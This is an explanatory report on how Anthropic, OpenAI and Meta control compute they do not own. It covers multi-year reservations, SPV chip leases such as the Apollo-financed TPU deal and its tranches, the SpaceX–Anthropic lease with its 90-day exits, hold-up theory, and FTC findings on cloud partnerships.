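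## What do AI developers hold when they do not own their chips?

OpenAI and Anthropic hold contracts, most of which give them the use of particular machines for several years. They often owe payment even if the machines stand idle. A developer with such a contract controls the chips' daily use much as an owner would, and takes on a good part of an owner's risk.

The contracts differ in who has title to the chips, who runs the site, who can move the chips to other work or another customer, and who loses money if demand for AI falls. The table lists them in order of how much control the developer has, from least to most. An SPV, or special purpose vehicle, is a company created for a single transaction.

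| Arrangement | Title to the chips | Operator | Who can reassign the chips | Who loses if demand falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly rental | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company, once the customer stops | Cloud company |
| Multi-year reservation | Cloud company | Cloud company | Developer, among its own jobs, until the term ends | Developer, up to its minimum payments |
| Campus built for one tenant | Cloud company | Cloud company | Developer, among its own jobs, until the term ends | Developer, then a cloud company with few other takers |
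| Lease from an SPV | SPV | Contractor working for the developer | Developer, until the lease ends or it defaults | Developer, then the guarantor and junior lenders |
| Joint venture for the buildings | Developer | Developer | Developer | Mostly the developer |
| Outright purchase | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer and its lenders |

### From hourly rental to purchase

A customer who rents by the hour pays only for what it uses and can leave at any time. The cloud company then rents the chips to somebody else, or loses money if nobody wants them. Hourly rental suits small experiments but is a poor way to train a frontier model, because a developer can't count on finding tens of thousands of connected chips free for months.

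A multi-year reservation solves that problem and is also cheaper. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of its compute spending, on short-term commitments that cost significantly more than comparable multi-year capacity, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). This helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter into a loss of $567 million. In return for the multi-year discount, a developer usually accepts a "take-or-pay" clause, under which it owes a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity.

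Project Rainier is Amazon's name for the computing capacity it built for Anthropic, most of it at the New Carlisle campus in Indiana. Amazon owns the buildings and the Trainium chips and runs the site, so Anthropic formally has little more than a very large reservation. But each side would find the other hard to replace, because Anthropic has adapted its software to Trainium and few other customers could take over so many of these chips at short notice.

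In April 2026 Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon's cloud business for up to five gigawatts of Trainium capacity, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Amazon promised to invest another $25 billion in Anthropic, with up to $20 billion dependent on milestones. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the milestones involve units of capacity and that Amazon's stake can't exceed 12%. If demand for Anthropic's models fell, Amazon would lose money both as Anthropic's cloud provider and as its shareholder.

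At Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, the buildings and the chips have different owners. In October 2025 Meta formed a joint venture in which funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl hold 80% and Meta holds 20%. The venture owns the buildings and their power and cooling equipment, at a planned cost of about $27 billion. Meta manages the construction, rents the finished campus and supplies its own chips.

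Meta can leave Hyperion early because its first lease lasts only four years, but it has guaranteed much of the buildings' value for the first 16 years of operation. 董 notes in *标杆“芯片融资”交易* that this guarantee let the venture's bonds trade like Meta's own. Investors evidently thought Meta still bore most of the risk, although it owned only a fifth of the venture.

A company that buys its chips outright, as Google does with most of its fleet, can use them for anything, rent them out or sell them. A buyer that has pledged its chips to a bank as collateral, as Alder did, keeps that freedom only while it repays the loan.

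### How Anthropic gets TPUs without buying them

The financing of Google TPUs for Anthropic is the best-documented case of a lease from an SPV. In June 2026, investors led by funds of the investment firm Apollo, and including Blackstone and several banks, committed $34.5 billion of debt to the SPV, AI XPV Platform. Apollo's structured-finance business, Atlas SP, added $800 million of equity and in effect owns the SPV, according to 董. The total is $35.3 billion, which most accounts round to $35 billion.

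The SPV uses this money to buy racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the debt, and the racks are the lenders' security. Epoch AI describes three groups of lenders, or tranches:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
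| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

A group of banks bought A1. The buyers of A2 include Athene, Apollo's insurance business, which wants safe long-term assets to match what it owes policyholders. If the SPV runs short of money, it pays the holders of A1 and A2 before the holders of B.

A backstop is a promise by a stronger company to cover part of the lenders' loss if the tenant stops paying. Broadcom, Google's partner on the TPUs, gave one to the A1 and A2 lenders because the deal sells more of its products. B pays 2.75 percentage points more than A2, but B lenders are also repaid after A2 lenders, so Epoch AI treats the difference as an upper limit on the backstop's value. On $24 billion, that limit is $660 million a year.

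The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the debt stays roughly in line with the hardware that secures it. They should have paid out around $24 billion by the summer of 2027.

A rough calculation shows what Anthropic might pay. With Treasury yields at about 4%, the average interest rate on the three tranches is close to 6%. Repaying $34.5 billion in five equal yearly payments at 6% would take:

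Yearly rent = $34.5 billion × 0.06 ÷ (1 − 1.06⁻⁵) ≈ $8.2 billion

At Epoch AI's conversion of one gigawatt of TPUs into about 1.4 million H100e, this would be 67 cents an hour for each H100e. That is about half the price of a three-year rental contract in August 2025, but that price also covered a building, electricity and staff. The true rent could be lower, since the lenders are also counting on the racks being worth something after five years.

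Broadcom has also agreed to lend to Anthropic directly. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and can pay the quarterly fees with up to $42 billion of notes, which are formal promises to pay later. Rijo reports that the notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a breach period. The interest compounds quarterly. At 9%, paying $1 billion of rent with notes would create a debt that grows to $1.56 billion in five years.

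### What happens to the racks after a default

If Anthropic stopped paying the SPV, Broadcom could take over the lease. It would then pay the rent itself and could look for another user. Little would change for the lenders, and the racks would not have to move.

Broadcom could instead have the racks sold. Suppose the SPV still owed the full $34.5 billion, which is the worst case, because in practice it draws the money gradually and pays some of it back along the way. Broadcom's maximum payment is $29 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, which found the figure in Broadcom's June quarterly report. Ignoring interest and fees, the losses would fall like this:

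| Racks sell for | A1 and A2 lenders (owed $30 billion) | Broadcom pays | B lenders (owed $4.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | Repaid in full | Nothing | Receive $3 billion |
| $15 billion | Repaid in full | $15 billion | Receive nothing |
| $0.5 billion | Lose $0.5 billion | $29 billion | Receive nothing |

Apollo's $800 million of equity would be gone in all three cases. The senior lenders would lose money only if the racks were almost worthless or Broadcom itself couldn't pay.

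The resale price is a major unknown, and Cape Fear Advisors found no filing that gives one. It would probably be low if Anthropic defaulted, because a default is most likely if demand for AI has collapsed, and other developers would then be selling chips too. TPUs also have fewer potential buyers than Nvidia's chips, because Google began selling them to outsiders only recently. Google itself might be the natural buyer.

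The SPV would hold title to the racks until the sale, mainly to give the lenders something to seize, but it would decide very little. Anthropic chooses how the racks are used while it pays, and Broadcom chooses among the remedies if Anthropic stops paying.

The debt isn't on Anthropic's balance sheet because the SPV is the borrower and Anthropic owes rent. But Broadcom told its shareholders that Anthropic's use of the capacity is "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success", so the lenders and guarantors are still relying on Anthropic.

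### The buildings have different owners

A separate set of companies is borrowing to build the data centers that will house the racks. Apollo (2026) announced that the TPUs would go into sites run by Fluidstack, a cloud company that develops and operates data centers for Anthropic. Epoch AI identified five such sites, with a total of 1.43 gigawatts of IT power and about $15.2 billion of debt. That is about $10.6 million of debt per megawatt, compared with roughly $34 million per megawatt for the TPUs. The comparison is loose because the sites' developers also put in their own money.

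The amount borrowed per megawatt is $7.7 million at Abernathy in Texas but about $13.3 million at River Bend in Louisiana and at a site called Meridian Arc. The difference could reflect higher costs or a larger share of debt.

At Lake Mariner, in New York State, companies set up by the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion and own the buildings. Fluidstack rents each building for ten years from the day it is ready, with two options to extend by five years. Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for installing and running the equipment. If Fluidstack stops paying rent, Google can either make up the missed payments and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

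Google's promise takes effect only when the lease begins. Until then, the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings, which may be one reason they charge 7.75%, more than the A2 lenders charge for the TPUs. Google has made similar promises elsewhere, and it now guarantees $44 billion of rent on buildings it will never own, according to *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres* (Dina, 2026).

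The leases also end at different times. Anthropic's chip lease lasts five years and Fluidstack's building lease lasts at least ten, so in the sixth year the building may need new chips and a new deal to pay for them. If Anthropic failed before then, Broadcom could end up with the lease on the racks and Google with the lease on the building. They would have to cooperate to keep the machine running, and they probably would, since they already work together on TPUs.

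### Who owns the Stargate sites?

Stargate is OpenAI's name for a group of data centers that it announced in January 2025 with SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX. The sites have several owners, and at the main ones OpenAI owns neither the buildings nor the chips.

The energy company Lancium developed the Abilene campus and appears to have kept the land. A joint venture of Blue Owl, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure financed and owns the buildings. Oracle rents the buildings, reportedly for 15 years, and fills them with Nvidia chips that it buys. OpenAI rents the computing power from Oracle.

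Oracle is the most exposed. Its wider contract with OpenAI is reportedly worth $300 billion over about five years, but its lease at Abilene lasts much longer. If OpenAI left at the end of that contract, Oracle would still owe a decade of rent and have many old chips. Anthropic has an equivalent problem at its Fluidstack sites, where it has taken on more of the long-term commitments itself.

Oracle's other Stargate sites broadly follow the same pattern, with a property developer providing the buildings and Oracle the chips. In Milam County, Texas, however, OpenAI has its own lease with SB Energy, a SoftBank company that is building the data center and will run it. OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy in January 2026, so OpenAI owns a small part of its landlord. That stake is closer to owning a site than anything OpenAI has at Abilene, but it doesn't determine who will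 own the chips.

### How much has Anthropic promised to pay?

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before selling shares to the public in the United States, was published on October 26. It left the total of Anthropic's compute commitments blank, and journalists reported different totals. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gave the lowest total. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, put the contracts at $800 billion.

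Amendments in November gave an official total, first $895.4 billion and then $900.9 billion, most of it for compute and the infrastructure around it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year from October 2026 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. That works out to about $117 billion a year from late 2027 through 2030, then an average of $30 billion a year until 2045.

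The first year's payments are slightly more than Anthropic's revenue for a year would be if sales stayed at their third-quarter level of $17.0 billion. Sales had grown by almost half since the previous quarter, so the company may well be able to pay, but it needs to keep growing. Its own customers have committed to spend much less. Kahn reports that in June Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, and that many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

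Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay its commitments if demand falls short. Those commitments have since grown several times over, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the same margin remains.

Anthropic owes about $276 billion of the total to three cloud companies. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum payments: Google is due $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, but only as the cloud companies deliver it. If a data center is late, Anthropic goes without that computing power but doesn't pay for it until it arrives.

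The filing also separates purchase commitments from leases. Under US accounting rules, a contract is a lease if the customer controls how a specific asset is used. If the supplier can freely substitute other equipment, the customer is normally buying a service. The split between the two is therefore a rough measure of the customer's control. According to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), Anthropic's purchase commitments grew from $54.6 billion to $265.6 billion in the first half of 2026. Leases it had signed but not yet begun grew faster, from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion.

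The longest commitments are for power and buildings. In some, which run for 20 years, Anthropic must pay rent that rises annually and cover fuel costs without limit. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a data-center company's electricity purchases. If the tenant fails, a lender can sell a rack of TPUs, but a gas plant built for one campus is worth little without a customer there.

### Are OpenAI and Anthropic becoming owners?

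By December 2026 Anthropic had gained much more control over its machines but still owned few of them. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, compared with $8.9 billion in compute and infrastructure expenses. Under a new approach that it calls "Anthropic Direct" in its filing, Anthropic leases chips itself and puts them in dedicated buildings that contractors run for it, instead of buying a finished service from a cloud company. The first such data center opened in 2026.

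This lets Anthropic secure the building early and choose the chips later. It can run its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it has some bargaining power when the building is ready. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, it also took a 20-year lease in July on about 401 megawatts at a TeraWulf site in Kentucky, due in 2027 and 2028.

Anthropic's August partnership with the Australian firm Macquarie and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, is another lease. Funds managed by Macquarie will jointly own Theseus Infrastructure with GIC, and Theseus will develop and run data centers designed for Anthropic. Anthropic will be the main tenant under long-term contracts. Dina reports that the partners gave no sites, sizes, dates or budget, so the planned data centers can't yet count as capacity.

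None of this replaces the cloud companies. An announcement of Anthropic's funding round on GIC's website says Amazon is still Anthropic's primary cloud provider and training partner, and mentions new agreements for up to five gigawatts with Amazon and another five with Google and Broadcom. But the filing predicts that capital spending and leases will make up a growing share of Anthropic's investment in compute.

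OpenAI has gone further in designing chips. Broadcom has shipped Jalapeño, the first accelerator made for OpenAI, according to AlphaSense's *Broadcom Inc Earnings*. Anthropic has discussed making a custom chip with Samsung, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. A developer that has its own chip design still needs someone to pay for the chips.

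OpenAI may get its own chips through the AI XPV Platform. Apollo's announcement names both OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers the platform is meant to serve, and sets a target of more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the price of the first deal, that would cost around $700 billion. According to SiliconANGLE, Broadcom was considering in September whether to guarantee the future value of chips for two leading AI developers. If OpenAI does get its chips this way, it will probably lease them from an SPV too.

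### What a single "owner" column hides

Epoch AI's ownership data have room for one company per chip. The cases above have up to four, even without counting the lenders:

| Machine | Owner of the buildings | Title to the chips | Who decides what runs | Likely "owner" in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Amazon | Anthropic | Amazon |
| Stargate Abilene | Crusoe and investors | Oracle | OpenAI | Oracle |
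| Hyperion | Blue Owl funds and Meta | Meta | Meta | Meta |
| Anthropic's TPUs at Lake Mariner | TeraWulf companies | AI XPV Platform | Anthropic | Anthropic |

Anthropic decides what runs at both New Carlisle and Lake Mariner, and another company holds title to the chips at each. Yet Epoch AI's rules for rented and jointly owned chips would probably attribute New Carlisle to Amazon and Lake Mariner to Anthropic.

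For predicting who could train a model, a lease from a financial company is much closer to ownership than a lease from a competitor. Amazon has its own AI laboratory and thousands of other customers, so it could use the chips at New Carlisle without Anthropic. An SPV has no researchers or other business, and its owners want only the rent.

However, the column can't show when a lease ends or who takes control after a default. At Lake Mariner, those details involve Broadcom and Google, neither of which would appear as the owner. The column also makes a change in contracts look like a change in wealth. If Epoch AI credits the planned TPUs to Anthropic, the company will look like a large owner in the data even if it never buys a chip.

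## Can an owner cut off a developer that rents?

Some owners can cut off a developer with three months' notice. SpaceX will be able to do this to Anthropic from January 2027, under contracts that could otherwise run until 2029. Most other large owners would have to break a contract or wait for it to end. No cloud company is publicly known to have taken chips away from a frontier developer, so any answer has to rely more on contracts and incentives than on precedent.

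### Hold-up and residual control

Economists call the danger to a renter "hold-up". Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian illustrated it with a printing press in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). A printer rents a press to a publisher for $5,500 a day, and the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can demand a lower price, because the printer would accept $3,600 rather than lose the business. Klein and colleagues call the $2,000 a day at risk the appropriable quasi-rent, the part of an asset's earnings that depends on keeping its present user.

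The user can suffer in the same way. If a publisher has promised a newspaper for tomorrow and no other press is available for a week, the printer can raise the price. Whichever side would find the other harder to replace has more to fear, so it will want a long contract or ownership before it commits.

The paper's main historical case was Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors. According to the paper, Fisher exploited a ten-year contract signed in 1919 until General Motors bought the whole company in 1926. In 2000, Ronald Coase disputed this account after examining the records. The paper's reasoning doesn't depend on Fisher Body, but the dispute shows how hard it is to prove that hold-up has happened.

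No contract can cover every situation, and an asset's owner decides how to use it in the situations the contract leaves open. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, calls this power the residual right of control. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), by Hart and John Moore, reduces it to the ability to exclude other people from the asset.

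An owner's ability to cut off a developer affects decisions long before the owner uses it. Suppose Cedar, the AI developer in the earlier example, could spend $40 million adapting its software to Alder's chips. Its work on those chips would then be worth $60 million more, but the adapted software would be useless elsewhere. If the rental contract is about to end, Alder can refuse to renew it, so the two companies would bargain and split the $60 million equally. Cedar would recover only $30 million of its $40 million, so it doesn't adapt the software. If Cedar owned the chips, it would keep the whole $60 million and go ahead. But Alder would have less reason to invest in running the machines well if Cedar could take them away.

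If Cedar had a complete contract, it would be as safe as an owner. Such a contract would fix the chips, the price and the term and cover every possible dispute, and a court would enforce it quickly.

The theory therefore predicts trouble over compute in situations that contracts don't cover, such as the end of a term, disputes over late or faulty machines, and above all the sale of new chips. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year. If its needs grow that fast, contracts covering every chip it uses today would cover a quarter of its needs in a year and a sixteenth in two. An owner could hold Anthropic back without breaking any contract by keeping the new chips Anthropic needs or selling them to someone else.

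The theory also predicts longer contracts for more specialised machines. Anthropic has a ten-year agreement with Amazon for Trainium chips, which few others could use. It also rents Nvidia chips, which suit almost anyone, from SpaceX under an agreement that either side can end within months. OpenAI's long contract with Oracle for Nvidia chips fits the theory less well, although a campus as large as Abilene would be hard to fill with other tenants whatever chips it held.

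### The SpaceX–Anthropic contract

In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs at its two Colossus sites to Anthropic, although Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had once called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" (IBTimes UK, *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, 2026). Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee for the first two months, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its share sale. After three months, either party could end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

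SpaceX wanted the short notice period, according to Musk. He called the deal a 180-day lease and wrote that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's", according to Reuters' *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*. He promised Anthropic a reasonable transition out of the lease, but added that if compute became very scarce, SpaceX "might need it back at some point". SpaceX also told investors in the prospectus that the contract let it take the capacity back for its own projects.

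SpaceX's lawyers went further in a June 1 letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, writing that either side could end the agreements without penalty and that if Anthropic left, SpaceX could easily find other customers for the chips or use them for its own models (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). They had a reason to play down the deal's importance, because SpaceX would have had to publish the contracts if its business substantially depended on them.

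By October the two companies had enlarged the deal and postponed the exit:

| | Terms in June 2026 | Terms in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full delivery | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Total if neither side leaves | $44–46 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
| First possible notice | about August 2026 | January and March 2027 |
| Earliest end | early November 2026 | early April and end of May 2027 |

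The October terms have two dates because there are two agreements. Most of the $120.5 billion isn't firm. Even if both agreements lasted until the end of May, the full fee from December onwards would come to only $18.6 billion. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, SpaceX's contract with Google has a similar exit, which either party can use after December 31, 2026. The clause seems to be SpaceX's usual practice, not a precaution against Anthropic in particular.

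The public terms don't show whether SpaceX held Anthropic up. If it did, Anthropic would have paid more for the same chips after the companies renegotiated, but neither has said how many chips the October terms cover. Anthropic does pay a lot for short-term capacity. If the GPUs it rented at Colossus 2 under the June terms were Blackwells, the deal covered roughly 550,000 H100e at about $3.10 an hour each, twice the price of a three-year contract in August 2025. Scarcity explains much of that premium, and so does Anthropic's own freedom to leave.

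### What would Anthropic lose?

Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including $5.0 billion on short-term commitments. The company doesn't name the supplier. SpaceX received $5.03 billion in the same quarter from a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. The two amounts are close enough to assume that nearly all the short-term compute came from SpaceX.

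SpaceX's share of the compute was smaller than its share of the bill, because its chips cost more. If they cost k times as much per unit as the rest:

SpaceX's share of compute = (5.0 ÷ k) ÷ (5.0 ÷ k + 4.86)

The share is 51% if the prices are equal, 34% if SpaceX charges twice as much, and 26% if it charges three times as much. Anthropic says only that short-term compute costs "significantly more", so a share of about 26% to 34% seems likely for the third quarter.

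SpaceX's share of Anthropic's computing power may be larger by the end of the year, because the monthly fee was due to rise from an average of about $1.7 billion to $3.1 billion. The higher fee would buy about 940,000 H100e at the $4.50 an hour that Google pays SpaceX for each one, or about 1.35 million at the June price. Anthropic's other suppliers provided at least 1.5 million, counting New Carlisle in late November and everything else Anthropic had from them at the end of 2025. SpaceX would supply between 38% and 47% of the total on these figures, but those are upper limits, since the other suppliers must have added chips during the year. Epoch AI cited forecasts in May that Anthropic would have five to six gigawatts by the end of 2026, in which case SpaceX's share would be closer to a fifth. A reasonable central guess is about a third.

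Losing a third of its compute wouldn't stop Anthropic from training models, but it would leave fewer chips for customers.

Ninety days' notice would barely give Anthropic time to open a new cluster, even if it built as fast as SpaceX, which opened the first cluster at Colossus 2 in 91 days, a month faster than at Colossus 1. SpaceX gives about two years as the industry's benchmark for a 100-megawatt data center on a new site, though it was advertising its own speed and may overstate how long others take. Anthropic would need buildings that were already under construction, or another cloud company with spare chips.

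*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts Anthropic's longer-term compute commitments at about $45.8 billion for the year to September 2027. Anthropic's long-term compute cost $4.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $19.5 billion a year, so the planned increase is about $26 billion. At full delivery, SpaceX's chips would cost $37 billion a year. If long-term compute costs half as much as SpaceX's, Anthropic could replace those chips for about $19 billion a year, which is less than the planned increase.

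On that estimate, Anthropic could replace everything SpaceX supplies by autumn 2027, four to six months after the earliest exits. That would use more than two-thirds of a year's planned growth and require the new sites to open on time. Suppliers could also fail to secure financing, buildings or permits. According to Anthropic's filing, $213.8 billion of its commitments either depend on such conditions or include a right to terminate, though nearly all of that money is due after September 2027.

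### How OpenAI loosened its ties to Microsoft

Microsoft had more power over OpenAI than SpaceX has over Anthropic, because for years OpenAI couldn't buy compute from anyone else without permission. OpenAI gradually bargained its way out:

| Date | Change in terms |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion and becomes OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider |
| January 2025 | OpenAI may use other clouds for new capacity, but Microsoft has a right of first refusal |
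| October 2025 | Microsoft gives up that right, OpenAI commits to another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft keeps a stake of about 27% |
| April 2026 | OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud company |

(SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) dates the exclusivity to 2023, but Microsoft's own announcement in 2019 already included it.)

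The right of first refusal let Microsoft take any new contract that OpenAI was about to give to a competitor. This is an example of control over growth, because Microsoft could keep OpenAI as a customer for its next data center even though OpenAI was formally free to look elsewhere.

Microsoft kept some privileges in 2026. It is still OpenAI's primary cloud partner, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI's products also appear first on Microsoft's cloud unless Microsoft can't or won't provide what they need (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*).

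OpenAI gained this freedom largely because it needed more compute than Microsoft was willing to build for it. Oracle, SoftBank and others were prepared to supply the rest, and OpenAI had agreements with Amazon and Google before the April amendment. Microsoft also had good reasons to agree, since it received a very large purchase commitment and, as a shareholder, would profit from OpenAI's growth even if OpenAI used Oracle's chips.

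OpenAI is only one case, and it was an unusually strong renter. It had hundreds of millions of users, and investors were ready to finance its machines. A smaller developer with a single supplier might have had to accept whatever terms it was offered. Microsoft also never tried to cut OpenAI off, so the case shows that a renter can get out of an exclusive contract, but it is little guide to what would happen if an owner did try to cut a renter off.

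### What would it cost an owner?

An owner that removes a tenant gains if a competing developer becomes weaker. Against this, it has to set several possible losses. It comes out ahead only if:

G > (R − R′) + D + s × L

G is what the owner gains from a weaker competitor. R is the rent the tenant pays, and R′ is what the owner would earn from the chips in their next-best use, which could be training its own models. R − R′ is the quasi-rent from the printing-press example. D is the damages for breaking the contract, s is the owner's share in the tenant, and L is the fall in the tenant's value.

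For SpaceX, nearly everything on the right-hand side could be small. Once it has given proper notice, D is zero. Forlini reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic, but doesn't name SpaceX as an investor. That leaves R − R′, which depends on whether SpaceX can find another customer for the chips. Anthropic apparently accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, and SpaceX's AI business lost about $2.5 billion in the first quarter, before the deal. SpaceX would lose $3.1 billion for each month the chips stood idle, but only $310 million a month if a new customer rented them for 10% less.

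The calculation is very different for Amazon, because New Carlisle's chips are so specialised that R − R′ is large. Amazon also has a stake in Anthropic, which was worth about $74 billion on paper when investors valued the company at $380 billion in February, according to Fortune (2026). If losing New Carlisle reduced Anthropic's value by a fifth, for example, Amazon would lose about $15 billion at that valuation. Anthropic's valuation has since reached $965 billion, so Amazon has more to lose now.

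Anthropic's suppliers own equity that gives them a financial interest in its success but much less control over it. According to Anthropic's filing, strategic business partners are the main holders of its Class N shares, which have no votes.

Damages could be larger still for an owner that broke a fixed-term contract. A court would normally start from the extra cost of replacing what the supplier had promised. If a developer had been paying $1.50 an hour for each H100e and had to pay $4.50 elsewhere, the difference on a campus the size of New Carlisle would be about $21 billion a year. The developer might recover much less, because cloud contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability. A lawsuit also takes far longer than a frontier developer can wait for chips, so the threat of damages is more useful for deterring an owner than for helping a developer that has already been cut off.

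Anthropic also protects itself by using several suppliers, so any one of them can do less damage by cutting it off if the others have machines running. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks using several suppliers gives Anthropic more room for error than a smaller developer would have, but distinguishes between capacity under contract and capacity with power and permits.

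Software makes it easier for a developer to switch to another owner's chips. Anthropic can already run its models on four companies' chips, and Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building the system that assigns jobs among them. In the theory's terms, Anthropic has reduced the part of its investment that is tied to one owner. Without the system, it would have to rewrite a lot of code before moving away from Trainium, but now the main obstacle is finding enough free chips.

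### Why an owner might do it anyway

When chips are scarce, cutting off a developer is cheaper for the owner and worse for the developer. Other customers are waiting, so R′ is close to R, and the developer has to join the queue for replacements. Epoch AI reported in May that GPU rental prices had risen by about 30% during 2026. SpaceX would find it cheapest to cut Anthropic off when Anthropic would find it hardest to replace the machines. Musk said SpaceX might want them back in that same situation.

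An owner with competing models has more to gain from cutting off a developer. SpaceX trains Grok, and in 2026 it agreed to buy Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers. Programming is one of Anthropic's main markets, so the purchase gives SpaceX another reason to want a weaker Anthropic. But SpaceX would lose a lot of rent if it took the chips back for itself. If Anthropic rents 940,000 H100e and Google 280,000, these two competitors account for about 70% of the 1.75 million H100e that SpaceX had in late November.

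Google has the strongest models of any company that owns a large fleet and supplies Anthropic, so its G is probably the largest. But Anthropic owes Google at least $121 billion, and Google owns a stake in Anthropic.

Suppliers can also learn about a competitor from its orders. Anthropic warns in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own needs first, and could learn things about its business and compute needs that would inform their strategies. Companies list almost every risk they can think of in such filings, so the warning is weak evidence that any supplier has done this. Suppliers could still plausibly learn this way, because a cloud company that knows when a developer has ordered 100,000 extra chips, and for how long, can guess when the developer plans a large training run.

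An owner can hurt a developer without cutting it off. It can deliver new machines late, give the newest chips to its own researchers first, or offer a worse price at renewal. The developer would struggle to prove that this was deliberate, because shortages and construction delays produce the same result.

### Have cloud companies done this before?

Owners have withdrawn services from customers other than AI developers. In January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network, over violent posts after the attack on the US Capitol. Parler was offline for about a month. It argued that its contract required 30 days' notice, but a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service while the case continued. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reports that the unit used them for mass surveillance. Neither customer competed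 with its supplier or needed nearly as many chips as a frontier developer.

Owners ration capacity more often than they cut a developer off. In 2025, Microsoft stopped accepting new subscriptions for parts of its cloud in some American regions because it was short of capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors in January 2026 that cloud revenue would have grown faster if Microsoft had given all its newly installed GPUs to cloud customers instead of using some for its own products and research. Microsoft thus put its own work ahead of paying customers when it was short of chips, a risk Anthropic warns about in its filing.

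The closest case of a supplier excluding a competitor involves models, not chips. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the direct access to its Claude models that it sold to Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned a shortage of compute. Windsurf could switch to other companies' models within days, but a developer that lost 300,000 GPUs could not replace them that quickly.

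### What have competition authorities found?

The US FTC ordered Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information in January 2024, and its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* a year later. The report covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The three cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total and were also developing their own AI models. The staff found that the investors had various rights to consultation, control or exclusivity, and that the developers had to spend much of the money on the investors' cloud services.

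The staff raised three concerns that closely match the theory. The partnerships might affect other developers' access to computing power and engineers, make it costlier for OpenAI and Anthropic to switch suppliers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that competitors couldn't get. FTC chair Lina Khan said such partnerships could "create lock-in" and "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs". These are warnings about what might happen, and the report didn't accuse any company of breaking the law.

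The report had little immediate effect. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined, supported only part of it. Ferguson became chair three days later, when the administration changed. That August, Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) still described the report's significance as uncertain. Some of the report's evidence is out of date, because OpenAI has since won the right to use any cloud.

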